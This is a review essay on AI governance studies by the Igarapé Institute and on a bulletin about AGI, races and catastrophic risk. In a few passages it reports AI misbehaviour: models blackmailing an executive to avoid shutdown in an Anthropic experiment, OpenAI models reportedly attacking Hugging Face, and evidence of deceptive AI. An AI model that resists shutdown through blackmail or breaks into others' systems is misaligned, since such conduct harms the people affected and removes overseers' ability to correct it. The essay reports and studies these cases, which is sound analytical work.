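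The brief's central claim is that rich countries worry mostly about the misuse of AI, while for poor ones "missed use" may be the greater risk. If global rules focus on control, they will favour large companies that can afford to comply, and poor countries will go without useful tools in health, farming and education. This differs markedly from the precautionary rule in the same three people's March 2023 essay. They try to hold both positions by arguing that innovation depends on public trust, which depends on safety rules. That is reasonable, but a health ministry deciding whether to adopt an unproven diagnostic tool would still get opposite advice from the two texts.

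The evidence for missed use is indirect and consists of two figures. The IMF estimated that 10 per cent more internet access in sub-Saharan Africa could raise growth in income per person by as much as four percentage points, but this concerns the internet rather than AI. In a survey, 94 per cent of chief economists expected AI to raise productivity in rich countries within five years, while 53 per cent expected it to do so in poorer ones.

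T20 Brasil's brief gives one example of an unsuitable imported rule and one of an unsuitable imported tool. Kenyan lawmakers proposed making AI companies buy a costly licence before releasing a model, an idea popular with American lawmakers and large American firms. Kenyan start-ups protested that it would stifle them. The city of São Paulo used facial recognition and predictive policing tools developed in the United States, despite fears that they would worsen racial discrimination. Better-informed officials might have prevented these decisions, but more influence over international rules would not have, because Kenyan politicians chose to copy the licence and São Paulo chose to use the software.

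The authors asked the G20 to do three things:

- negotiate a statement of goals for AI governance that reflects the priorities of its members from the Global South;
- bring together the ministers responsible for the digital economy to plan shared policies and train officials;
- create an Equitable AI Development Forum, through which countries could share datasets and computing power, test new rules together and pool money, much as the alliance Gavi does for vaccines.

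They did not ask for a world AI agency or treaty, which they considered insufficient and politically impossible.

### The 2025 database

In June 2025 the Igarapé Institute published the second survey, *Governance Gaps*, by Sehajleen Kaur of Stanford University with Katherine Aguirre and Muggah. It introduced the AI Governance Ecosystem Database, which expanded the earlier dataset to 734 instruments from 78 countries and regional organisations.

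The authors again started with the OECD's repository, which then held over 800 initiatives. Where the OECD listed a policy's parts separately, they kept only the main policy, and they kept only items with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title. They also dropped anything from before 2017, the year of Canada's national AI strategy, which Stanford regards as the first. They added the older inventories, trackers run by law firms, and the results of Google searches such as a country's name followed by "AI policy". Podcasts and YouTube channels helped them spot recent developments. They then sorted each item by type, issuer, region and the principles it endorsed.

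| Year | Instruments in the January 2024 survey | Instruments in the June 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 48 | 51 |
| 2018 | 116 | 118 |
| 2019 | 121 | 130 |
| 2020 | 77 | 79 |
| 2021 | 52 | 60 |
| 2022 | 24 | 101 |
| 2023 | 15 | 98 |
| 2024 | not covered | 77 |
| All years from 2011 | 473 | 734 |

The two surveys count nearly the same number of instruments up to 2021. But for 2022 and 2023 the new total is five times the old one, so most of the decline reported in 2024 came from missing data. About 160 of the 261 additional instruments date from those two years, and only 77 from 2024. The newer survey also shows a decline at the end, and this time the authors say outdated sources may be the reason.

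Regional shares hardly changed between the two surveys. Europe and North America issued 63 per cent of the instruments in the first survey and 61 per cent in the second, which groups Central Asia with Europe. Sub-Saharan Africa stayed at 2 per cent. But Kaur, Aguirre and Muggah report faster growth in the Global South, whose share of new instruments rose from 20 per cent in 2017 to 38 per cent in 2024. Some of the high growth rates reflect small starting numbers, such as sub-Saharan Africa's 300 per cent, which is a rise from three instruments to 12.

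### What the count can and can't show

A tally of documents measures how much governments and companies publish about AI, but not whether anyone enforces the documents or whether they change how people build AI. The United States led the Igarapé Institute's 2025 ranking with 131 instruments but had no binding AI law in effect. President Trump revoked the country's best-known instrument, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, in January 2025.

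The authors acknowledge that laws and binding agreements make up only about 3 per cent of the total, and most of the 12 laws were still proposals. In January 2025 they found only three comprehensive AI laws in force, in the European Union, China and Peru. Even so, the headline figures give a company's voluntary pledge the same weight as the EU's AI Act.

They also admit that the database needs constant updating, that some governments publish less than others, and that the OECD's list leaves out companies and civil society. They don't mention language as a limitation, though their sample search terms and title filter are in English. The filter would miss a Portuguese or Arabic document unless someone had translated its title. The study therefore probably undercounts documents from the countries it is about. This could exaggerate the divide, but probably didn't create it, because the gap between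 Europe and Africa is so wide.

Some of the trends may also come from the choice of sources. The jump from nine instruments in 2016 to 51 in 2017 is partly due to the authors excluding earlier instruments from their largest source. The sources may also partly explain the South's rising share. AlgorithmWatch's inventory supplied 22 per cent of the Northern entries but only 6 per cent of the Southern ones, and according to the bulletin's annex it was last updated in April 2020. Losing a source of mostly Northern documents after that date would raise the South's share even if nothing else had changed.

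There are also plain mistakes. A table of instruments by income group lists 105 for low-income countries and three for upper-middle-income ones. The labels must be swapped, because China alone, an upper-middle-income country, has 27.

### One South or several?

China also complicates the category "Global South". The Igarapé Institute uses a UN definition that includes all of Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea. By that definition, China (27), India (25) and Singapore (24) issued 76 of the South's 183 instruments, more than two fifths. Yet the institute also lists China among the powers that dominate AI rule-making, and it calls Peru the only developing country with a binding AI law, which is true only if China is not a developing country. Without China and Singapore, the divide would look considerably wider.

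Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, reject the idea of a single South. They sort countries by what they are able to do and by what they want from AI policy, and describe four types:

- **Development-first:** most African Union members, which want AI mainly for farming, health, education and public services.
- **Rule-balancing:** the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, which uses flexible, voluntary guidance to avoid choosing between American, European and Chinese rules.
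- **Sovereignty-shaping:** India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which have enough money or market power to pursue their own agendas.
- **External-embedding:** Pacific island and Caribbean states, which largely adopt templates from UNESCO, the EU or regional bodies.

Capability here includes data centres, research, investment, skilled people and working regulators. Cai and Guan write that publishing a national strategy "does not, in itself, constitute governance capability", which directly challenges measuring the divide by counting documents. Brazil, for example, has only five instruments in the institute's database, fewer than Mexico, but it used its G20 presidency to push for rules friendly to development.

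Their typology puts most of Africa in one type, repeating on a smaller scale the oversimplification they criticise. They also treat China as one of three outside powers and speak well of its cheap infrastructure and open models, which is convenient for a Chinese university presenting its work at a Shanghai AI conference, though they mention the risk of dependence. Still, the typology is more useful than a single divide for deciding what to offer each country. Fiji may need a ready-made template and help applying it, while India needs computing power and a say in technical standards.

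### How far the requests had been met by 2026

The request for a statement of Southern priorities came closest to being met, though not by the G20. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first of the global AI summits held in the Global South. Narayanan and Danish, writing for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, report that 92 countries had signed the summit's declaration by March. The first of its seven themes is wider access to AI resources. It also takes note of a charter on spreading access to AI and a platform for sharing successful uses. Both resemble parts of the proposed Forum, but the declaration commits no one to paying for them. At the summit, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and computing power in developing countries, which was still a proposal in May.

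The United Nations went further than the brief had asked and created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits for all governments. The General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to two. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who had sat on the institute's task force. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) covered its warning about uneven adoption, a concern the institute shares. But Bengio was mainly concerned about deception and catastrophic harm. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him on "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior" and reports his statement that science cannot yet rule out catastrophic harm. Two years earlier, the institute's guide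 for policymakers had called the risk of AI systems going rogue "largely hypothetical".

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, also roughly matched the request for a meeting of ministers. It drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists among the points of agreement that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI, not merely access to it, which is close to what Cai and Guan had argued.

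Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, credit the Dialogue with wider participation, since more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they object that it has no authority to turn those suggestions into obligations for companies or governments. They also question the assumption that more access to AI is always good for poor countries, an objection that applies equally to the G20 brief's argument about missed use. The United States, home to many of the companies the rules would need to cover, did not take part.

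The next session will be in New York in May 2027. Narayanan and Danish want later sessions held in the Global South, partly because visa and travel problems make it hard for people from developing countries to attend in Geneva or New York.

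## Artificial general intelligence and the idea of a race, 2025 and 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most kinds of intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. Muggah had paid little attention to either before October 2025, and the 2024 guide for policymakers had played down the risk of rogue AI. But in *An Inflection Point in the AI Race*, Muggah (2025) wrote that aligning superintelligent systems with human values was "a practical and urgent imperative". The paper is one of the Igarapé Institute's Global Futures Bulletins, and Muggah is its only author.

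### When AGI might arrive

Muggah writes that no one knows whether or when AGI will emerge. The forecasts he collects range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century. He cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who in August 2025 expected AGI within five to twenty years. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, published two months after the bulletin, gave a narrower range of 2030 to 2040, "or even earlier".

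In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". RAND's definition covers only cognitive work, so a system that could do every office job but couldn't fix a pipe might meet RAND's definition but not OpenAI's. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) found definitions that extend to a new form of superintelligent life. Muggah writes that AGI would "rival human cognition across domains,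 or eclipse it altogether", which gives a government nothing to measure. Later events have made the early end of his range look more likely than the late end, but his forecasts can't be scored properly without a measurable definition.

### The warning signs

Muggah names three signs that AGI may be approaching: reasoning across many domains, early self-improvement, and the ability to plan strategically without human direction.

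The evidence for general reasoning is now strong. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments with no written instructions, where they have to work out the goal, the rules and a plan. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that connects models to the test, and 99.9 per cent when the software let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. The gap suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in memory between steps. The result is also evidence of planning, at least inside a test.

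Self-improvement is harder to judge because Muggah gives no example of it. In its strong form, an AI system would design a better successor, which would design a better one still, with little human help. In a weaker form, engineers use AI to speed up their work on the next model. This is now routine, since AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. It can greatly shorten development, but it is not the closed loop that people usually fear.

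Muggah also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed "strategic bargaining" when faced with shutdown. He appears to mean an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers gave each model control of a fictional company's email, where it read that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down that afternoon. Each model resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, which the word "bargaining" understates. The researchers had deliberately closed off gentler options, and they knew of no such case in real use.

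He says the tests reveal gaps in safety training and don't prove "survival instincts", but in the next sentence he sees hints of "a nascent will to persist". He adds that agents in Sugarscape, a simulated world where they must gather food to stay alive, behaved as if they wanted to preserve themselves. None of the links on that page leads to a Sugarscape study. One leads to a 2022 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity, which presents an argument rather than an experiment.

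Better evidence of dangerous autonomy came from outside staged tests in July 2026, when OpenAI's models reportedly attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) puts "gone rogue" in quotation marks when describing the incident and rejects the idea of an imminent AGI apocalypse. However, an AI system doesn't need a will to survive to break into another company's computers, and the owners of those computers have the same problem whether or not it has one.

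Computer security may also be a better place to look for warnings than Muggah's three signs. A World Economic Forum council on AGI, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and Akiko Murakami of Japan's AI Safety Institute, proposed looking there in a July 2026 briefing paper, because its members think frontier advances may show up in hacking and cyber defence before they show up in benchmarks. It is at least easier to check whether a system broke into a server than whether it has begun to plan strategically.

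### Odds of catastrophe

Muggah collects published estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The lowest is from a forecasting tournament, where "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. AI specialists in the same tournament put it at 3 per cent. Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years. The highest, 99.9 per cent, is from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence.

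The estimates in Muggah's table cover different outcomes. The philosopher Toby Ord's 10 per cent is for any existential catastrophe, including a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. Muggah describes it correctly in his text but lists it as "extinction" in the table. An older survey put the chance of a merely "bad" outcome at 33 per cent. Two of the eight rows also come from a single 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts worded its question about the risk in several ways, and the table presents the answers to two of these wordings as separate surveys, so two groups of researchers appear to have independently arrived at a median of 5 per cent.

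Muggah fairly concludes that the spread shows profound uncertainty, but that doesn't mean every figure deserves equal weight. The superforecasters had good records on questions that resolve within a few years, though nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction. Even the specialists' 3 per cent would be a far higher risk than most governments accept from a nuclear plant, so the case for precautions doesn't depend on Yampolskiy being right.

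### Money, jobs and electricity

Nearly half of the bulletin deals with nearer-term questions. Muggah says AI may be both a bubble and a boom, as the dot-com crash ruined investors but left behind the infrastructure of the modern internet. As evidence of a boom, he cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI will add $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030. His evidence of a bubble is an MIT report that 95 per cent of companies' AI projects produced no measurable value. That report was based on a few hundred projects and interviews at an early stage of adoption, so it is not strong evidence about what the technology could do.

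Two of his other figures are misleading:

- **Jobs.** He writes that AI could disrupt close to 100 million jobs by 2030. The number seems to come from the World Economic Forum's 2025 jobs report, which expected 92 million jobs to disappear because of several trends, including ageing populations and the shift to clean energy. The same report expected 170 million new ones.
- **Electricity.** He writes that data centres' energy use will quadruple by 2030. The International Energy Agency projected that for data centres built for AI. It expected the total for all data centres to roughly double.

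Muggah treats military and systemic risks more carefully. He fears that rival automated systems could escalate a conflict before people can intervene, especially if armies connect them to nuclear command or early-warning systems. He also warns that one faulty model could spread failures through banks, power grids and hospitals. This extends to AI the argument about connected systems in *Terra Incognita*.

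Muggah is least convincing on quantum computing. He says its "looming fusion" with AI could cut training times from months to days, but he cites no evidence, and AI labs still train models on conventional chips. He also expects future systems to demand something like rights, and cites a post on OpenAI's public user forum in support.

### What Muggah recommends

Muggah ends the bulletin with two broad futures, one in which cooperation makes AI a source of shared prosperity and one in which "autonomous systems set the terms". He does not fully develop these or any other scenarios. He cites *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional account of how superhuman AI might arrive, mainly to support his view of the investment boom.

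Muggah wants governments to set up oversight bodies with technical staff, make developers disclose how they train and deploy models, and require safety tests before a company scales up one of the most advanced, or "frontier", systems. He proposes tax credits for secure AI and penalties for unsafe releases. He also wants international agreements on AI in cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons, modelled on nuclear treaties. He advises companies to audit their models, hire people to attack them in tests, and buy chips and data from more than one source.

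The requirement to test before scaling is the most important of these, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Muggah writes that rivalry between the United States and China makes progress "all but unstoppable" and that better governance inside companies is "improbable". A binding test would slow developers down, so it would need the cooperation of governments and companies that he describes as unable to slow down. He also wants company boards to create AI risk committees that report to senior executives. Such a committee is supposed to check those executives, so it would do better to report to the board.

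The recommendations include no specific advice for countries that don't build frontier models, even though these countries can't use some of the same measures. Kenya, for example, can't require safety tests before a company trains a model in Texas. Muggah notes that Brazil is becoming a standard-setter for Latin America and that India prefers guidelines for each sector, but the recommendations mention the Global South only as a place where philanthropists should fund training and public-interest research. The lack of specific advice is surprising after two years of work on the AI governance divide.

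Cecil Abungu and co-authors argue that the Global South should care about highly capable AI even though it builds almost none of it. The bulletin gives a good reason to agree, although Muggah doesn't draw it out. If failures spread across borders within minutes, as he says, a country's exposure depends on how much it relies on these systems, not on whether it built them. A ministry that runs its hospitals on a foreign model bears the risk of a bad update but has no say in the decisions of the company that issues it.

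A health minister might answer that malaria and unreliable electricity come first, and that a country with three AI specialists shouldn't assign them to superintelligence. That is a reasonable objection to building a national AGI institute, but some precautions cost little. A government can write incident reporting into its contracts with AI suppliers, keep a manual fallback for essential services, and join its neighbours to negotiate with suppliers as one large customer. These steps would also help with ordinary software failures, and they suit most of the countries the institute writes about better than the bulletin's list does.

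### A frame that is "comforting – and wrong"

Muggah returned to AGI in a 2026 essay for the World Economic Forum. He opened by observing that decision-makers often describe AGI as a race, and called that frame "comforting – and wrong."

This is blunter than the bulletin but does not reverse its position. In October 2025 Muggah used the word "race" in his title, but he attributed the idea of a winner-takes-all contest to others and called several of its assumptions "brittle". His reasons were that AGI might never arrive, that developers were running short of good data and turning to smaller specialised models, and that hardware was becoming more efficient. He therefore concluded that cooperation was improbable but not impossible.

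Some of those reasons have held up better than others. Few people would now base a policy on AGI never arriving. A shortage of data did not stop developers from building stronger general-purpose models, as GPT-6 Astra shows. The point about efficiency was always unclear, since cheaper computing could bring more competitors into a race. Muggah also says elsewhere in the bulletin that efficiency won't keep up with demand. The bulletin's claim that the race frame is wrong therefore needs better support, and other writers have provided some.

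### Is there a race that someone wins?

President Trump put the opposing view to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes his summary, "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." The reasoning is that if the first country to build such a system gains a permanent military and economic advantage, a country is better off being reckless to finish first than losing the race by being careful.

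Whether that is right depends heavily on how much second place is worth, as an invented example shows. Countries A and B can each race or take care. Winning is worth 100 points, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If both take care, each has an even chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If only one races, it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and the risk rises to 15 per cent. If both race, each again has an even chance of winning, but the risk is 30 per cent.

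| What the countries do | A's average score if second place is worth 0 | A's average score if second place is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 47.5 | 85.5 |
| A races, B takes care | 76.5 | 83.3 |
| A takes care, B races | 8.5 | 69.7 |
| Both race | 35 | 63 |

When second place is worth nothing, A does better by racing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and end up with 35 points instead of 47.5. When second place is worth 80, A does better by taking care, whatever B does. The danger is the same in both columns. Trump's slogan is based on the first column, and if leaders believe it, their behavior will make the race real.

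The first column would be correct in some circumstances. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a 2023 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander accepted that a race could matter if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months became overwhelming. He was sceptical of this scenario because computing power limits how fast AI can improve itself. He also saw a case for racing if someone worked out how to make AI safe, since the rest of the world would then want the careful developer to finish first.

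Events have partly tested this argument. If Huang and Brockman are right, someone achieved AGI in September 2026, but no country won everything that month. Trump's supporters can reply that the decisive threshold is superintelligence, the word he used. That reply saves the argument by moving the threshold, and nobody can say in advance how far it might move again. A writer in Asia Times similarly complains that Washington has organised its AI strategy around something it can neither define nor measure.

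Katja Grace noted in a 2023 essay for TIME that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but in an AI race "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so rushing could be the losing move. In *Against Racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion from national self-interest alone, arguing that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and overlook the alternatives.

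Racing toward AGI can also be dangerous well before anyone reaches it. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The simulation is weak evidence of what governments would do, but it shows how a move meant to win the race can raise the chance of war.

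Companies still compete for customers, and both governments want the military advantages. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the World Economic Forum that things could go wrong "if we're all racing" too fast for guardrails. In September he called on the leading labs to slow how fast they improve their models. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, Demis Hassabis backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, thinks the proposal was designed to fail. Even so, several of the most powerful people in the industry were now asking for a slower pace, whereas a year earlier Muggah had written that company representatives rejected any pause because it would reward laggards.

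The United States has not let rivalry rule out all cooperation either. Within two weeks of Trump's speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States would propose a system for it and China to warn each other of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The United States and the Soviet Union similarly set up a hotline during the Cold War while they kept building missiles. A warning system would be more consistent with Muggah's 2025 view that competitors can cooperate than with a flat claim that the race frame is wrong, because the competition is real and only the idea of a final winner is an assumption.

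### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

Other critics would drop the subject altogether. Hanna and Bender call AGI "a vague signifier" that helps technology companies collect money and avoid accountability. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that warnings of doom serve the same companies by casting the builders of AI as humanity's indispensable guardians. O'Sullivan adds that politicians debating extinction are not discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm tracks. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that governments can use the prospect of a marvellous or terrible future as an excuse to leave today's systems alone.

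Hattiangadi and colleagues worry about the race itself. They consider the reckless construction of data centres a bigger threat than rogue machines because of its effect on the climate. Muggah shares part of this concern and devotes a section to electricity, but he treats it more as a constraint on AI than as a harm caused by the race.

The critics are right about the definition, as Huang and Brockman demonstrated. They are less convincing when they suggest that the technology isn't coming. In June 2025 Hanna and Bender wrote that the term did not refer to any particular imminent technology, and 15 months later a model was solving unfamiliar environments that it had to figure out for itself. It is also not obvious that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Independent audits and incident reports would help warehouse workers as well as people who fear a loss of control.

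Muggah's own record lends the charge some support, though. The institute's earlier papers dealt with Kenyan data labellers and facial recognition in São Paulo. The AGI bulletin mentions bias in hiring, credit and policing in half a sentence and doesn't mention data labellers.

### AI among colliding risks

In another 2026 essay for the World Economic Forum, *Leaders should plan for colliding risks, not isolated crises*, Muggah lists what worries chief executives: war, cyberattack, AI and global warming.

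Independent work supports that approach. Cremades (2026) summarised a study in the journal *One Earth* that ranked 15 emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophe. Five centre on AI and six on climate change. AI in nuclear weapons systems ranked first, followed by states that lack the capacity to govern. Nearly all 15 involve institutions too weak to respond, and Cremades warns that if governments tackle threats one at a time, new ones will arise from the same causes. The ranking reflects expert opinion, so it can't establish how likely any of these disasters is.

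On this view, the pursuit of AGI can be dangerous even if no country ever wins the race. An AI system well short of superintelligence could misread a radar signal during a war that a drought had helped to start. Planning for that risk means keeping people in charge of weapons and keeping communication open between rivals, whichever country has the better model.
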